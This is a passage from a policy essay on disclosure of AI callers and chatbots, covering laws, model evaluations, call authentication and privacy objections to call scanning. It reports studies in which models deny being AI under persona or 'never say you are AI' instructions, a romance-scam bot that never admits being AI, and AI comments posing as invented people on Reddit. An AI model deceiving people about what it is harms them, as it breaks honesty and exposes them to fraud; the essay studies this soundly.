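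Debt collection shows why the groups' test covers more than fraud. They cite a 2023 survey in which 11% of collection agencies used AI or machine learning and another 48% were developing or considering it. The debt may be genuine and the request for payment lawful, so nothing would trigger a fraud warning. Yet a debtor who believes a human is listening might describe an illness or a divorce in the hope of sympathy. The groups would place the duty to disclose on the caller, who knows whether it uses AI, so their test doesn't imply that an assistant should guess. But the test does treat mistaking an AI for a human as a problem even when nobody is committing fraud.

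### Deception without a suspicious request

The main objection to warning only about harm is that some deception does damage even when nobody asks for money, codes or secrecy. A good example is an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, summarises the moderators' account. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts without telling the forum. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

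The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts claimed invented identities, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers measured success in "deltas", which forum members award to comments that change their minds, and the accounts collected 137.

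Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the researchers' draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This estimate deserves caution because the draft was anonymous and deltas record only the changes of mind that people choose to announce. The draft also reported that users never suggested that AI had written the comments, although the forum exists to scrutinise arguments.

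The researchers argued that the experiment was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers abandoned the study.

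A fraud detector would have flagged nothing, because there was no suspicious request. Yet anyone persuaded by the supposed survivor's account of sexual assault was relying on an invented experience.

The best reply is that the invented survivor was the problem, and the comment would have misled readers just as badly if a researcher had written it by hand. An assistant that warns about harm could count false testimony as a harm and remind the reader that a moving personal story from an anonymous account may be untrue, whether a person or a machine wrote it. An assistant looking for AI would have had little evidence, since it would have seen only a few paragraphs that a human had already checked. Even Reddit, which could compare all the accounts, didn't know about the experiment until it was over.

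AI increases the scale of such deception more than this reply assumes, because a small team can now keep dozens of invented people arguing for months. The reply also doesn't help a woman who tells a new friend about her divorce when the friend is a program that never asks for anything. A supporter of harm-based warnings could count her mistake as a harm, but the assistant would then have to tell her whenever it had strong evidence that her friend was a program.

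## The case for leaving disclosure to the speaker and the channel

Whoever runs the woman's new friend already knows that it is a program. Her assistant can only infer this from the friend's messages, and may be wrong. Some people therefore argue that whoever runs an AI should disclose that it is one, and that the phone system or messaging app should confirm who is calling or writing. If both did so reliably, an assistant would have much less to guess.

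### The shibboleth rule

Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes that every autonomous AI identify itself when asked by "any agent (human or otherwise)". A shibboleth is a word or custom that reveals which group someone belongs to. Most of the paper's authors were linguists, psychologists or computer scientists, and one was a justice of California's Supreme Court.

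Their opening example is a phone call from a debt collector who knows everything about your finances, has no sympathy and keeps repeating the same bad repayment options. Learning that she is a bot with a fixed menu might calm you down, or at least help you see that pleading is pointless. The example doesn't depend on fraud, since the debt may be real and the bot may be working as the agency intended.

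The bot would back up its spoken "yes" with a cryptographic token, a piece of data that software can check, which marks the bot as artificial and identifies the product. For agents that learn from their surroundings, the token would also carry a fingerprint of the agent's ownership and training history, so that someone could trace who was responsible for its behaviour.

Any agent may ask for the token, so a user's assistant could request it at the start of a call and tell the user the result. This would still be a third-party warning, but it would rest on the other side's own declaration, so the assistant wouldn't have to analyse the voice or writing style.

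The Stanford group left several problems open. A crisis counselling bot might work only if callers believe it is human. Customer service staff might use a language model to turn a few typed words into smooth paragraphs, and it isn't clear whether this arrangement counts as an autonomous agent. The group also worried that people might pretend to be bots to escape blame, and asked how to stop them from faking tokens.

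Faked tokens are a minor problem in fraud. A fraudster wants his bot to pass as human, so he has no use for a token that identifies it as an AI, and he can leave the token out. A caller with a valid token is an AI, but a caller without one could be a person or a bot whose owner ignores the rule.

### California's bot law

The Stanford group saw California's bot law, SB 1001, as a sign that their shibboleth rule was coming. The law took effect in July 2019, and its main provision is much narrower than that rule. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and so promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

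Under the California law, a prosecutor would have to show intent to deceive someone in order to make a sale or influence a vote. The law doesn't cover a bot that befriends someone and never asks for anything. It probably doesn't cover phone calls either. *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which seems to exclude telephone calls.

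AB 410 would have extended the disclosure duty to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. This would have been much closer to the Stanford proposal. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European rule applies whether or not anyone means to deceive. Article 50 of the AI Act, which includes the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), didn't postpone that duty. The only grace period was for machine-readable marks on the output of systems already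 on the market, and it ended on 2 December.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. It need not do so when the AI is obvious, or when the law authorises the system to detect or investigate crime, so the police may run an undercover bot. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

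In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) reads the exception for obvious AI as covering only cases where an average person would have "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. Calling a bot an "assistant" is too vague to count as disclosure, and a notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough.

For phone calls, the guidelines recommend a spoken statement at the start and say that a distinctive tone alone is not enough. The Dalek-style voices that Raghavan and Schneier proposed would therefore probably need a spoken statement as well.

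The guidelines also require disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is or seems likely to be confused about it. European law includes the on-demand part of the shibboleth rule and adds a declaration up front, which helps people who never think to ask. Agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts must also disclose whom they are acting for. A restaurant owner would learn that the caller is a program and which customer sent it.

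The rule exempts several kinds of synthetic party, including automated translation tools. A tenant who reads over an AI-drafted complaint and sends it himself also need not mention the AI. But a company isn't exempt merely because an employee could have stepped in; someone must actually have reviewed the message and sent it.

A separate duty to label deepfakes applies to a human fraudster who uses a cloned voice. The duty exempts personal, non-professional use, but the guidelines count any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. It therefore seems to require career fraudsters to label their cloned voices, though they are unlikely to comply.

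### The newer American laws

Utah's law is closest to the shibboleth rule. Under the version described by DLA Piper (2026), a seller using generative AI must disclose it if a consumer asks, unless the seller has already done so clearly. Members of state-regulated professions must disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions. The original law covered more, but businesses complained that it was too broad. Since May 2025, the consumer has had to make a "clear and unambiguous request", according to Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*.

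According to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, Maine has required businesses since September 2025 to disclose, without being asked, any chatbot that could make a reasonable consumer think a person is replying, but the law doesn't specify when in the conversation they must do so.

Most of the recent laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) identifies New York's law, passed in May 2025, as the first. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve as of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

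All twelve put the duty on the operator, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public. Most require disclosure only if a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, but *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists five states that require it regardless. Six states require a reminder every three hours for all users.

Washington's law also requires operators to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human. Eichen and Leong say Connecticut's law does too, while Tobey and colleagues treat Washington's as the only law that protects adults this way. Such a ban affects role-play, because a user might want a character who insists on being human.

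| Law | Who must disclose | When | Main exceptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, since July 2019 | Anyone using a bot online to deceive people about a sale or a vote | No set time | Bots used for other purposes or without intent to mislead | The section sets none |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | The provider | By the first interaction, and when someone asks | Obvious AI; authorised crime detection | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
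| Utah, until July 2027 | Sellers and regulated professionals | Sellers when asked; professionals at the start of high-risk interactions | Sellers who have already disclosed | Remedies include injunctions and repayment of gains |
| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | The operator | Regularly, at least every three hours | Business uses such as customer service | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's companion law, since January 2026 | The operator | When a reasonable person would be misled | Business uses such as customer service | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
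| Washington's companion law, from January 2027 | The operator | At the start and every three hours | Bots used only for customer service | Up to $7,500 per violation; users can also sue |

The exception for customer service leaves out much of what people are unsure about. In the British survey behind *RealityTest*, 90.2% of the experiences people reported involved commercial contexts, mainly customer service. Utah's and Maine's laws cover those conversations, but most of the companion laws don't.

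These laws all put the duty to disclose on whoever makes or runs the AI that is talking. None of them requires an assistant to tell its user that someone else is synthetic. Even laws that make platforms label other people's content don't require an assistant to judge whether a stranger on a private call is synthetic.

The closest thing to such a duty is a sentence in the European guidelines that an agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on output from another AI system instead of a human. Taken literally, the sentence requires the agent to repeat only that it is an AI. But there would be little reason to single out those moments unless the user was also meant to learn about the other AI. On that reading, a shopping agent that got its price from a shop's bot would have to say so. The sentence still wouldn't cover an assistant listening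 to its user's own call.

### Testing whether models admit to being AI

A law can require a company to disclose its bot, but whether the bot answers honestly when a user asks depends on the underlying model. Gausen and colleagues think developers should build honesty about being an AI into the model itself. A company can leave a label off its website, and a phone call can't display one. A model trained to admit that it is an AI would do so in any product that used it.

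Their proposal distinguishes a model's identity from its role. A companion bot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but if someone asks "Are you human?", it must step out of character and say that it is an AI. Users who enjoy the role-play can continue it as long as they don't ask whether the bot is human.

To find out how far models were from this standard, Gausen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI, a voice model. They combined 20 ways of asking with 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 text answers per model. They also played the questions aloud to GPT-4o and EVI in six synthetic voices, which gave another 42,000 answers for each.

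Most of the models disclosed reliably only under plain instructions, and EVI did not do so even then. The "Jane, aged 20" persona lowered disclosure although it included no instruction to hide being an AI, and an order to stay in character lowered it further. Disclosure stayed below 25% under an order never to admit to being AI, even when the researchers put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" in front of the instructions.

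These questions were short and came from researchers. *RealityTest*, from the same institute, used questions that 784 people in 49 countries typed or spoke in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. It tested 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. For the main comparison, the researchers used only direct questions about whether the model was human or AI, and gave the models no instruction about disclosure.

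In text, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, at 92%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 86%. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and Mistral Large 8%. In speech, the rates ranged from about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for GPT-Audio. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the rankings matter less than the factors that raised or lowered the rates.

The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure, against 18% for the model. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions, and a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

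Disclosure also varied by role. In text, models disclosed 72% of the time when collecting information, but only 23% of the time in financial scams and 17% in dating. Asking was therefore least reliable where a hidden bot could do the most harm. Playing a romantic match may itself prompt a model to seem human.

The researchers then gave different instructions to the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often, this time only in English. These models disclosed in 75 to 91% of answers when given no role and in 52 to 78% when given one. When given the single sentence "Never say you are AI", they usually did not disclose, and a similar instruction had the same effect in the tests by Gausen and colleagues.

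The two evaluations got different results for speech. All four models that *RealityTest* tested in both speech and text disclosed less often in speech, by one to ten percentage points, although the spoken and written questions differed. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech, while EVI's results were mixed. A company that tests its bot only in text therefore can't assume that the phone version will behave the same way.

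Gausen and colleagues argue that built-in honesty would still hinder fraudsters, who would have to suppress it or risk the model admitting it is an AI when a victim asks. At present, a fraudster can suppress it by typing a sentence, and the romance-baiting bot that Gressel and colleagues tested never admitted to being AI. Developers could make suppression harder by rewarding models for answering truthfully, training them to resist instructions to lie, or adding a filter that catches evasive answers. A fraudster could respond by retraining an open-weight model, but that takes more skill than writing a prompt.

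They also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model disclose. It would be easy to remember, but they rejected it, partly because fraudsters would know which phrase to train their models to ignore. People who had never heard of the phrase would get no protection.

### How Google checks where a call comes from

Authentication doesn't rely on the caller's honesty. In June 2026 Google introduced fake call detection, which deals with scam calls that appear to come from a number in the victim's contacts. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) gives the example of a call that shows "Mom" on the screen and sounds exactly like her.

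When a real contact calls, her phone silently sends a confirmation to the recipient's phone. The confirmation is end-to-end encrypted, so nobody in between can read it, and it travels over Rich Communication Services (RCS), the standard that has been replacing ordinary text messages. If the confirmation arrives, the recipient sees nothing unusual.

If the confirmation is missing, the recipient's phone queries the contact's real phone. If the reply shows that the contact's phone isn't making a call, the recipient gets a warning that someone may be faking the contact's number, with advice to hang up at once.

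The second step makes the system much more useful. A missing confirmation could just mean that the mother uses an older phone, but if her phone replies that it isn't making a call, that is strong evidence that someone is faking her number.

The system never analyses the voice. It would warn about an impostor who imitated the mother without any AI, and it would give no warning if she called from her own phone through a speech device or a translator. The man with motor neurone disease, whose speech device set off an alert at the dentist's, could call his friends without triggering a warning. The system also avoids the arms race between voice cloning and voice detection, because a better clone doesn't change what the mother's phone reports.

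But it protects only a narrow set of calls. Both people need Android 12 or later, with Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps installed and RCS available. It therefore doesn't cover calls with friends who use iPhones or calls made through other apps.

A fraudster can also avoid the check by calling from an unknown number and saying, in the daughter's cloned voice, that she has lost her phone. The check then has no contact's phone to query. From Google's description, a warning seems to depend on a reply from the contact's phone, so there may be no warning if that phone is switched off. And if a thief calls from a stolen phone, the call will pass the check.

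Even a correct confirmation shows only which phone is calling. A man who pressures his elderly mother to sign over her house would pass fake call detection because he really is her son. An assistant that warned about harmful requests could still help her.

Google built the feature on an open standard, so other companies could adopt it. It has also launched a similar check for banks, called verified financial calls, which warns users when someone impersonates their bank. Wider adoption would close some of the gaps, but calls from strangers would still go unverified.

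### Proving that someone is a person

For conversations with strangers, *Personhood Credentials* (Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets its holder prove to an online service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check that each applicant is a person and give them only one credential. Cryptography would stop services from linking the holder's activity across sites.

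A personhood credential is almost the reverse of the shibboleth rule, under which a token marks its owner as a machine and a dishonest operator would rather not have one. Because the credential marks its owner as human, fraudsters would want as many as they could get. The limit of one per person is meant to stop a fraudster from equipping a thousand bots.

The trade-off is that people would have to prove to an issuer that they are human before they could be anonymous to everyone else. The issuer would learn who had applied, even if it couldn't track what they did afterwards. If many services required a credential, people who couldn't get one, or didn't trust the issuer, could lose access to ordinary conversations. An issuer that could refuse or cancel credentials would have a good deal of power over who gets to speak.

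A credential also doesn't prove that a person is writing the messages, because its holder could sell it or let a bot use it. Nor does it prove good intentions, since a human romance fraudster could have a valid credential of his own. The woman whose online engineer wants $8,000 would learn that a person is behind the account, and she might then be more willing to send the money.

European law may bring credentials for machines first. The Commission's guidelines suggest that agents could use the EU's digital identity wallets to prove their identity and their authority to act. This would resemble the Stanford group's token. Companies with honest agents would have a reason to adopt it, since a restaurant may be more willing to take a booking from an agent it can verify.

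### What a missing signal tells the user

Fraudsters will ignore all of these disclosure rules, because a fine for failing to announce a bot won't deter someone who is already stealing people's savings. The rules bind legitimate companies, but few of their bots would have defrauded anyone.

Supporters can reply that the absence of authentication becomes a warning once authentication is common, but it is weak evidence of fraud while few genuine calls are authenticated. Suppose a bank's customers receive 10,000 calls supposedly from the bank, 100 of them are fraudulent, and fraudsters can never produce the bank's authentication signal. If only 10% of the genuine calls carry the signal, 8,910 genuine calls arrive without it. About 1.1% of the calls without the signal are then fraudulent, which is hardly more than the 1% rate among all the calls.

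If 90% of the genuine calls carry the signal, the share of calls without it that are fraudulent rises to about 9%. At 99%, only 99 genuine calls lack it, and the share is about half. The numbers are invented, but they show why a missing signal is weak evidence of fraud until nearly all honest callers use it. Google's query to the contact's phone partly avoids this problem because it can get a useful answer about one contact even if few other people have the feature.

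The reply works for authentication but not for self-disclosure. Honest humans have nothing to disclose, so a caller who says nothing about AI could be a human or a lying bot, no matter how well legitimate companies comply. Widespread compliance might even help lying bots, because people used to hearing bots announce themselves could start to treat silence as a sign that the caller is human.

Disclosure rules would, however, make an assistant's guesses more useful rather than replace them. If pharmacies, airlines and debt collectors all declared their bots, a smaller share of undeclared synthetic voices would be harmless, so a detector's alert would deserve more attention. Some would still be harmless, such as those of people using speech devices or translators.

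Authentication helps most with people and companies the user already knows. A daughter's phone can respond to a verification request, and a bank can register its phone numbers. But the engineer from the dating app has no earlier connection to the woman for a phone to check. Even a perfect system could confirm only that his messages all come from the same account.

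## The privacy case against checking conversations

A check for a synthetic voice or a fraudulent request has to process the words, voice or face of another party who never agreed to it. It has to do this in every conversation it covers, because nobody knows in advance which ones are fraudulent. Most of the people on the millions of calls that KT's service has analysed were presumably honest. Google's fake call detection, by contrast, can warn a user without analysing what is said on the call.

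A user can agree to such a check for herself, but a friend who rings her to talk about a miscarriage hasn't agreed to let software analyse the conversation and may not know it is happening. Some privacy advocates see this as a reason to ban certain kinds of checking, however accurate they become.

### What the FCC asked

In August 2024 the FCC adopted a Notice of Inquiry about tools that analyse a call as it happens to detect fraud or AI-generated voices, alert the person who answered, and perhaps block similar calls later. The FCC uses such notices to gather information before deciding whether to propose rules. This one appeared in the Federal Register together with the proposed exemption for people who speak through assistive devices.

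The FCC gave three main examples. Google was testing the feature that became Scam Detection, which runs on the user's phone. Microsoft's Azure Operator Call Protection runs inside a phone company's network, analysing calls and alerting subscribers to likely fraud. OriginStory was developing a way to confirm that a voice is human as the person speaks, and to embed a watermark that stays with the audio until it reaches the listener. This method wouldn't need to analyse what the caller says, but someone who speaks through a device would presumably not get the watermark.

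The FCC called the tools promising but said they pose "significant privacy risks". Calls contain very sensitive information, and the companies that would analyse them already hold personal details about their users. The FCC wanted to know how long these companies keep call data, whether they share it, and whether they use it to train their models.

### The fraudster's veto

The hardest question in the inquiry was whether the caller should have to consent. Requiring consent would let a fraudster block the check by refusing, but without that requirement, honest callers would have no say when companies they know nothing about process their conversations.

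A fraudster who refused the check would risk being hung up on, since a user may well not stay on the line with a "bank" that won't let her phone check the call. But honest callers would refuse too, and a fraudster could have an excuse ready, such as a bank policy against recording. A refusal, like a missing authentication signal, would be strong evidence of fraud only if very few honest callers refused.

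Google's beeps are a compromise, because they notify the caller without requiring an answer. A caller who dislikes being monitored can hang up, and if a fraudster does so, the user is safer. But the beep also alerts fraudsters, who can then choose their words carefully or move the conversation to another app. An honest caller may not know what the beep means.

The FCC also raised the possibility of limiting what companies may do with a call, whether or not anyone consents. It could restrict them from recording the call, keeping a transcript or other data about it, disclosing its content, or using the analysis for anything except deciding whether to alert the recipient. This seems the best answer to the dilemma, because a fraudster can't veto such limits and an honest caller doesn't have to know about them to benefit. In its strictest form, the last limit would rule out LG Uplus's practice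 in South Korea of passing fraud alerts to a bank. None of the limits would satisfy a caller who objects to any software listening.

### An inquiry without a result

The FCC has not settled any of this. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft included the questions about call analysis in the proposed rule, but the FCC moved them to the inquiry before adoption, which gave it more time to gather information. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the whole proceeding under long-term actions. The last event it records is the end of the comment period in October 2024, and it lists the next action as "undetermined".

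The FCC has also addressed robocalls in ways that don't require anyone to listen to a call. Carr (2026) complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that some phone companies where calls originate do too little to vet their customers. In July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter filing rules for its database of phone companies, because a company removed from the database can't send calls to American networks.

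Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported in October that the FCC was also considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices without prior consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

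Checking where calls come from is much less intrusive than listening to them, but it can't show whether the voice is synthetic. American phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to sign calls digitally and vouch for the caller's number. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the system has access only to a call's routing data, so it can't show whether the call is a scam or whether the caller will use AI. Only about 45% of call traffic is fully signed.

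### The call for a ban

The National Consumer Law Center and 25 other consumer, privacy and legal aid groups asked the FCC to ban phone companies from analysing the content of calls inside their networks. These groups take fraud seriously, since they also campaign against scam calls and represent many of the victims.

One of the groups' two main objections was security. Each of the three largest American carriers had recently suffered at least one data breach affecting a million or more subscribers. A system that listened to calls for signs of fraud would give criminals another reason to break in, and subscribers could do nothing to protect themselves. They also worried about who would control the data if a company that held it went bankrupt or was sold.

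The groups also objected that people would stop speaking freely. People call the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline partly because they believe the conversation is confidential. Counsellors are encouraged to call them back, and a network that scanned incoming calls could analyse those conversations too. The groups had the same concern about calls with doctors and lawyers. They gave no figures for how many people would be put off, but even a small number would matter on a suicide line.

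The groups were more tolerant of programs that users install themselves and can turn off. They wanted users to choose such a program after buying the phone, with a plain and prominent description of what it does, and opposed pre-installing it or adding it through an update. In its own summary, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2024), which helped write the comments, called network-level monitoring an "indiscriminate invasion of people's privacy" and recommended tools on the device that consumers control. In reply comments that November, the National Consumer Law Center (2024) and three other groups repeated their "vehement opposition" to network-wide listening.

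This is not an endorsement of today's call assistants. The device-level programs that the groups cited mostly didn't monitor live conversations. One sent unknown callers to voicemail and transcribed their messages, while others judged callers by data such as their numbers, or answered on the user's behalf. Google's Scam Detection does listen to live conversations. Users have to turn it on for calls, as the groups wanted, but it comes with the phone instead of being a separate program. The version for text messages is on by default.

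### Better safeguards for immature tools

Another privacy group was less hostile. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) says checking private calls involves privacy risks "with or without consent", but encourages the FCC to keep investigating. The group described the tools as new, error-prone and barely studied. A tool that flagged too many people could cut off real callers, perhaps especially non-native English speakers, and one that missed synthetic voices could falsely reassure users. The group therefore thought specific requirements might be premature.

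Some of this is out of date, since Scam Detection has moved well beyond testing. But the companies still publish little about their error rates. An inaccurate check is also harder to justify on privacy grounds, because every caller gives up some privacy and the user gets less protection.

The Future of Privacy Forum suggested data minimisation (collecting and keeping only what the task requires) and purpose limitation (not using the data for anything else). It also suggested confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor handles the data so that other software, and ideally the computer's operator, can't read it. A phone company could run a fraud check inside that protected part and release only the result. This would weaken the security objection to network-level analysis, but it wouldn't give the caller a choice, and someone calling a crisis line would have to trust a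 safeguard that few people understand.

### Whether phones should scan at all

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects even to checks that run on the phone. When Google demonstrated its call scanning in May 2024, she called it "incredibly dangerous" in a post quoted in *Google’s call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn*. She thought it prepared the way for client-side scanning, in which software inspects conversations on people's own devices. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a message to show it to the user, and software on the phone can read it then.

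Whittaker fears that a phone that can listen for signs of fraud could soon listen for signs that someone is seeking reproductive care or planning to expose an employer. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly predicted that AI models would one day examine people's calls and texts to "detect and report illicit behavior".

The call feature that Google describes doesn't fit this prediction, since the analysis stays on the phone and only the owner gets an alert. Reporting users to the police would require a different product, and probably a government demand. But Whittaker argues that the first product could easily become the second. The hard part is building software that understands calls and putting it on millions of phones, and after that, changing what it detects might take only an update.

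Some companies have already moved in the direction she described, though for much more sympathetic reasons. LG Uplus's alerts can reach relatives and a bank, and Google's opt-in mode for messages sends them to the cloud. Google also has a check that runs on the phone, but a user who then reports a conversation as spam shares the sender's details and recent messages with Google and phone companies. If the sender is honest, some of his private messages have left the phone because of a false alarm. Such features can help victims of fraud, but they also show that a promise to keep a conversation on the phone may not cover what happens after a warning.

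### Wiretap laws

American federal law generally prohibits intercepting a call, but one party's consent normally makes it lawful. A user who turns on a call checker probably gives that consent. The National Consumer Law Center and its partners argued that a phone company can't rely on this exception if neither party has agreed. The law also lets phone companies monitor calls to check service quality, but the groups said this only allows them to check whether the line works, not what people say on it.

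Several states require consent from everyone in the conversation. In California, a third party may not read or learn the contents of a call in transit without every party's consent, and nobody may record a confidential conversation without it. Victims can sue for $5,000 per violation. A check that saves no audio may avoid the rule on recording, but it could still break the rule on learning a call's contents.

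The privacy case depends largely on whether the checking software counts as the user's own tool or as a third party. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google because its AI had listened to their calls to help customer service agents. Google argued that it was only providing a tool. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead, partly because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models. By that reasoning, a checker that keeps everything on the user's phone is in a much stronger legal position than one that sends the call to its maker. However, the ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether Google had broken the law.

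### Voiceprints and EU data protection

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private entity to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A call assistant would struggle to get a written release from a stranger in the first five seconds of a call. A deepfake detector in a video meeting could raise the same problem for every participant.

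The Act doesn't define "voiceprint", so it isn't clear whether it covers a check for synthetic speech. Such a check estimates whether a machine made the voice, and needn't establish whose voice it is. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone, which helps the makers of detectors. But in 2022 a federal judge let a customer sue McDonald's over drive-through software that analysed voices, even though it was used to take orders. LG Uplus's app would be at greater risk in Illinois because it also looks for matches with voices from earlier frauds, which comes much closer to identifying people.

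Keeping the data on the phone may help here too. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over the fingerprint and face scans that unlock Apple's devices, because the scans stayed on devices users controlled. But those users had chosen to have their faces scanned, unlike a stranger on a call. The Act also applies to individuals, so the stranger might in theory sue the user.

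The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data as especially sensitive when someone uses it to identify a particular person. A check for synthetic speech might escape this rule if it doesn't identify the speaker. But a recording of an identifiable caller is still personal data, and if she mentions an illness, the stricter rules on health data may also apply.

The regulation exempts purely personal activities, which probably covers someone who checks their own calls. A company that processes the calls on its servers isn't exempt. It would need a legal basis, and could cite fraud prevention, which the regulation recognises as a legitimate interest. It would also generally have to inform the caller. The EU's separate ePrivacy Directive is stricter for phone companies. It requires member states to prohibit others from listening to communications without the consent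 of the users concerned, unless the law authorises it. Analysing calls at the network level would therefore probably need the consent of both parties, and a fraudster could refuse.

### Three ways to check a conversation

Pasting a chat into an assistant raises different problems from monitoring a call. The woman messaging the engineer from the dating app already has his messages, so nobody intercepts anything. She shares only the conversation that worries her. Most people would think it reasonable to show such messages to a friend.

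A user may paste six weeks of messages into an assistant, including what the other person has told her about his health and family. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company may store the messages or use them for training. If he is honest, he has lost more privacy than a caller whose words a phone analyses for a few minutes and then discards, and he will probably never find out.

| Objection | On-device analysis | Network-level analysis | A pasted chat |
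|---|---|---|---|
| The user has no choice | Met if the feature is off until she turns it on | Not met unless the phone company asks her first | Met, since she chooses each conversation |
| The other party hasn't agreed | Not met, though the phone can announce the check | Not met without an announcement and a way to refuse | Not met |
| A breach could expose private conversations | Largely met if nothing leaves the phone | Not met, though confidential computing could help | Only partly met, since the company may store the chat |
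| The scanning could expand to other topics | Not met, since an update could change it | Not met, and a change could affect every subscriber | Largely met, since the assistant sees only what she shares |

All three methods analyze the conversation without the other party's agreement. This is easiest to justify for on-device analysis, provided the phone stores nothing and shares information only with the user. It is hardest to justify for network-level analysis, which would monitor everyone's calls, although it could protect people who would never turn on an app, including some of the most vulnerable.

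### Anonymous speakers

Privacy also includes being able to speak anonymously. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that laws requiring bots to identify themselves can threaten the anonymity of humans. Labeling a bot doesn't reveal who runs it, but enforcing the law can expose people who speak anonymously. If someone accuses an anonymous account of being an undisclosed bot, its owner may have to prove that he is human, and the easiest way is to reveal his identity.

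An early draft of California's bot law would have required platforms to accept and investigate reports of undisclosed bots. People could have harassed opponents by reporting them as bots. The final law left out this requirement. American courts strongly protect anonymous speech, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Lamo and Calo also worried that a system for finding and labelling bots would help governments and companies censor people.

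A private warning avoids most of these problems. If a user's phone displays a warning that a caller is probably synthetic, nobody orders the caller to identify himself, and no platform closes his account. The user has always been free to distrust a stranger or hang up. The constitutional argument doesn't apply, because it concerns what a government may force people to do.

A weaker version of the argument holds, because a warning can make anonymity harder to keep even when no law requires callers to identify themselves. Suppose a nurse calls a journalist anonymously to report that her hospital is hiding deaths, and uses software to disguise her voice. The journalist's phone correctly warns him that the voice is synthetic. He could reasonably ask her to prove that she is real, but a video call would show her face and a staff card would reveal her name. She may hang up instead, and he would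 lose the story.

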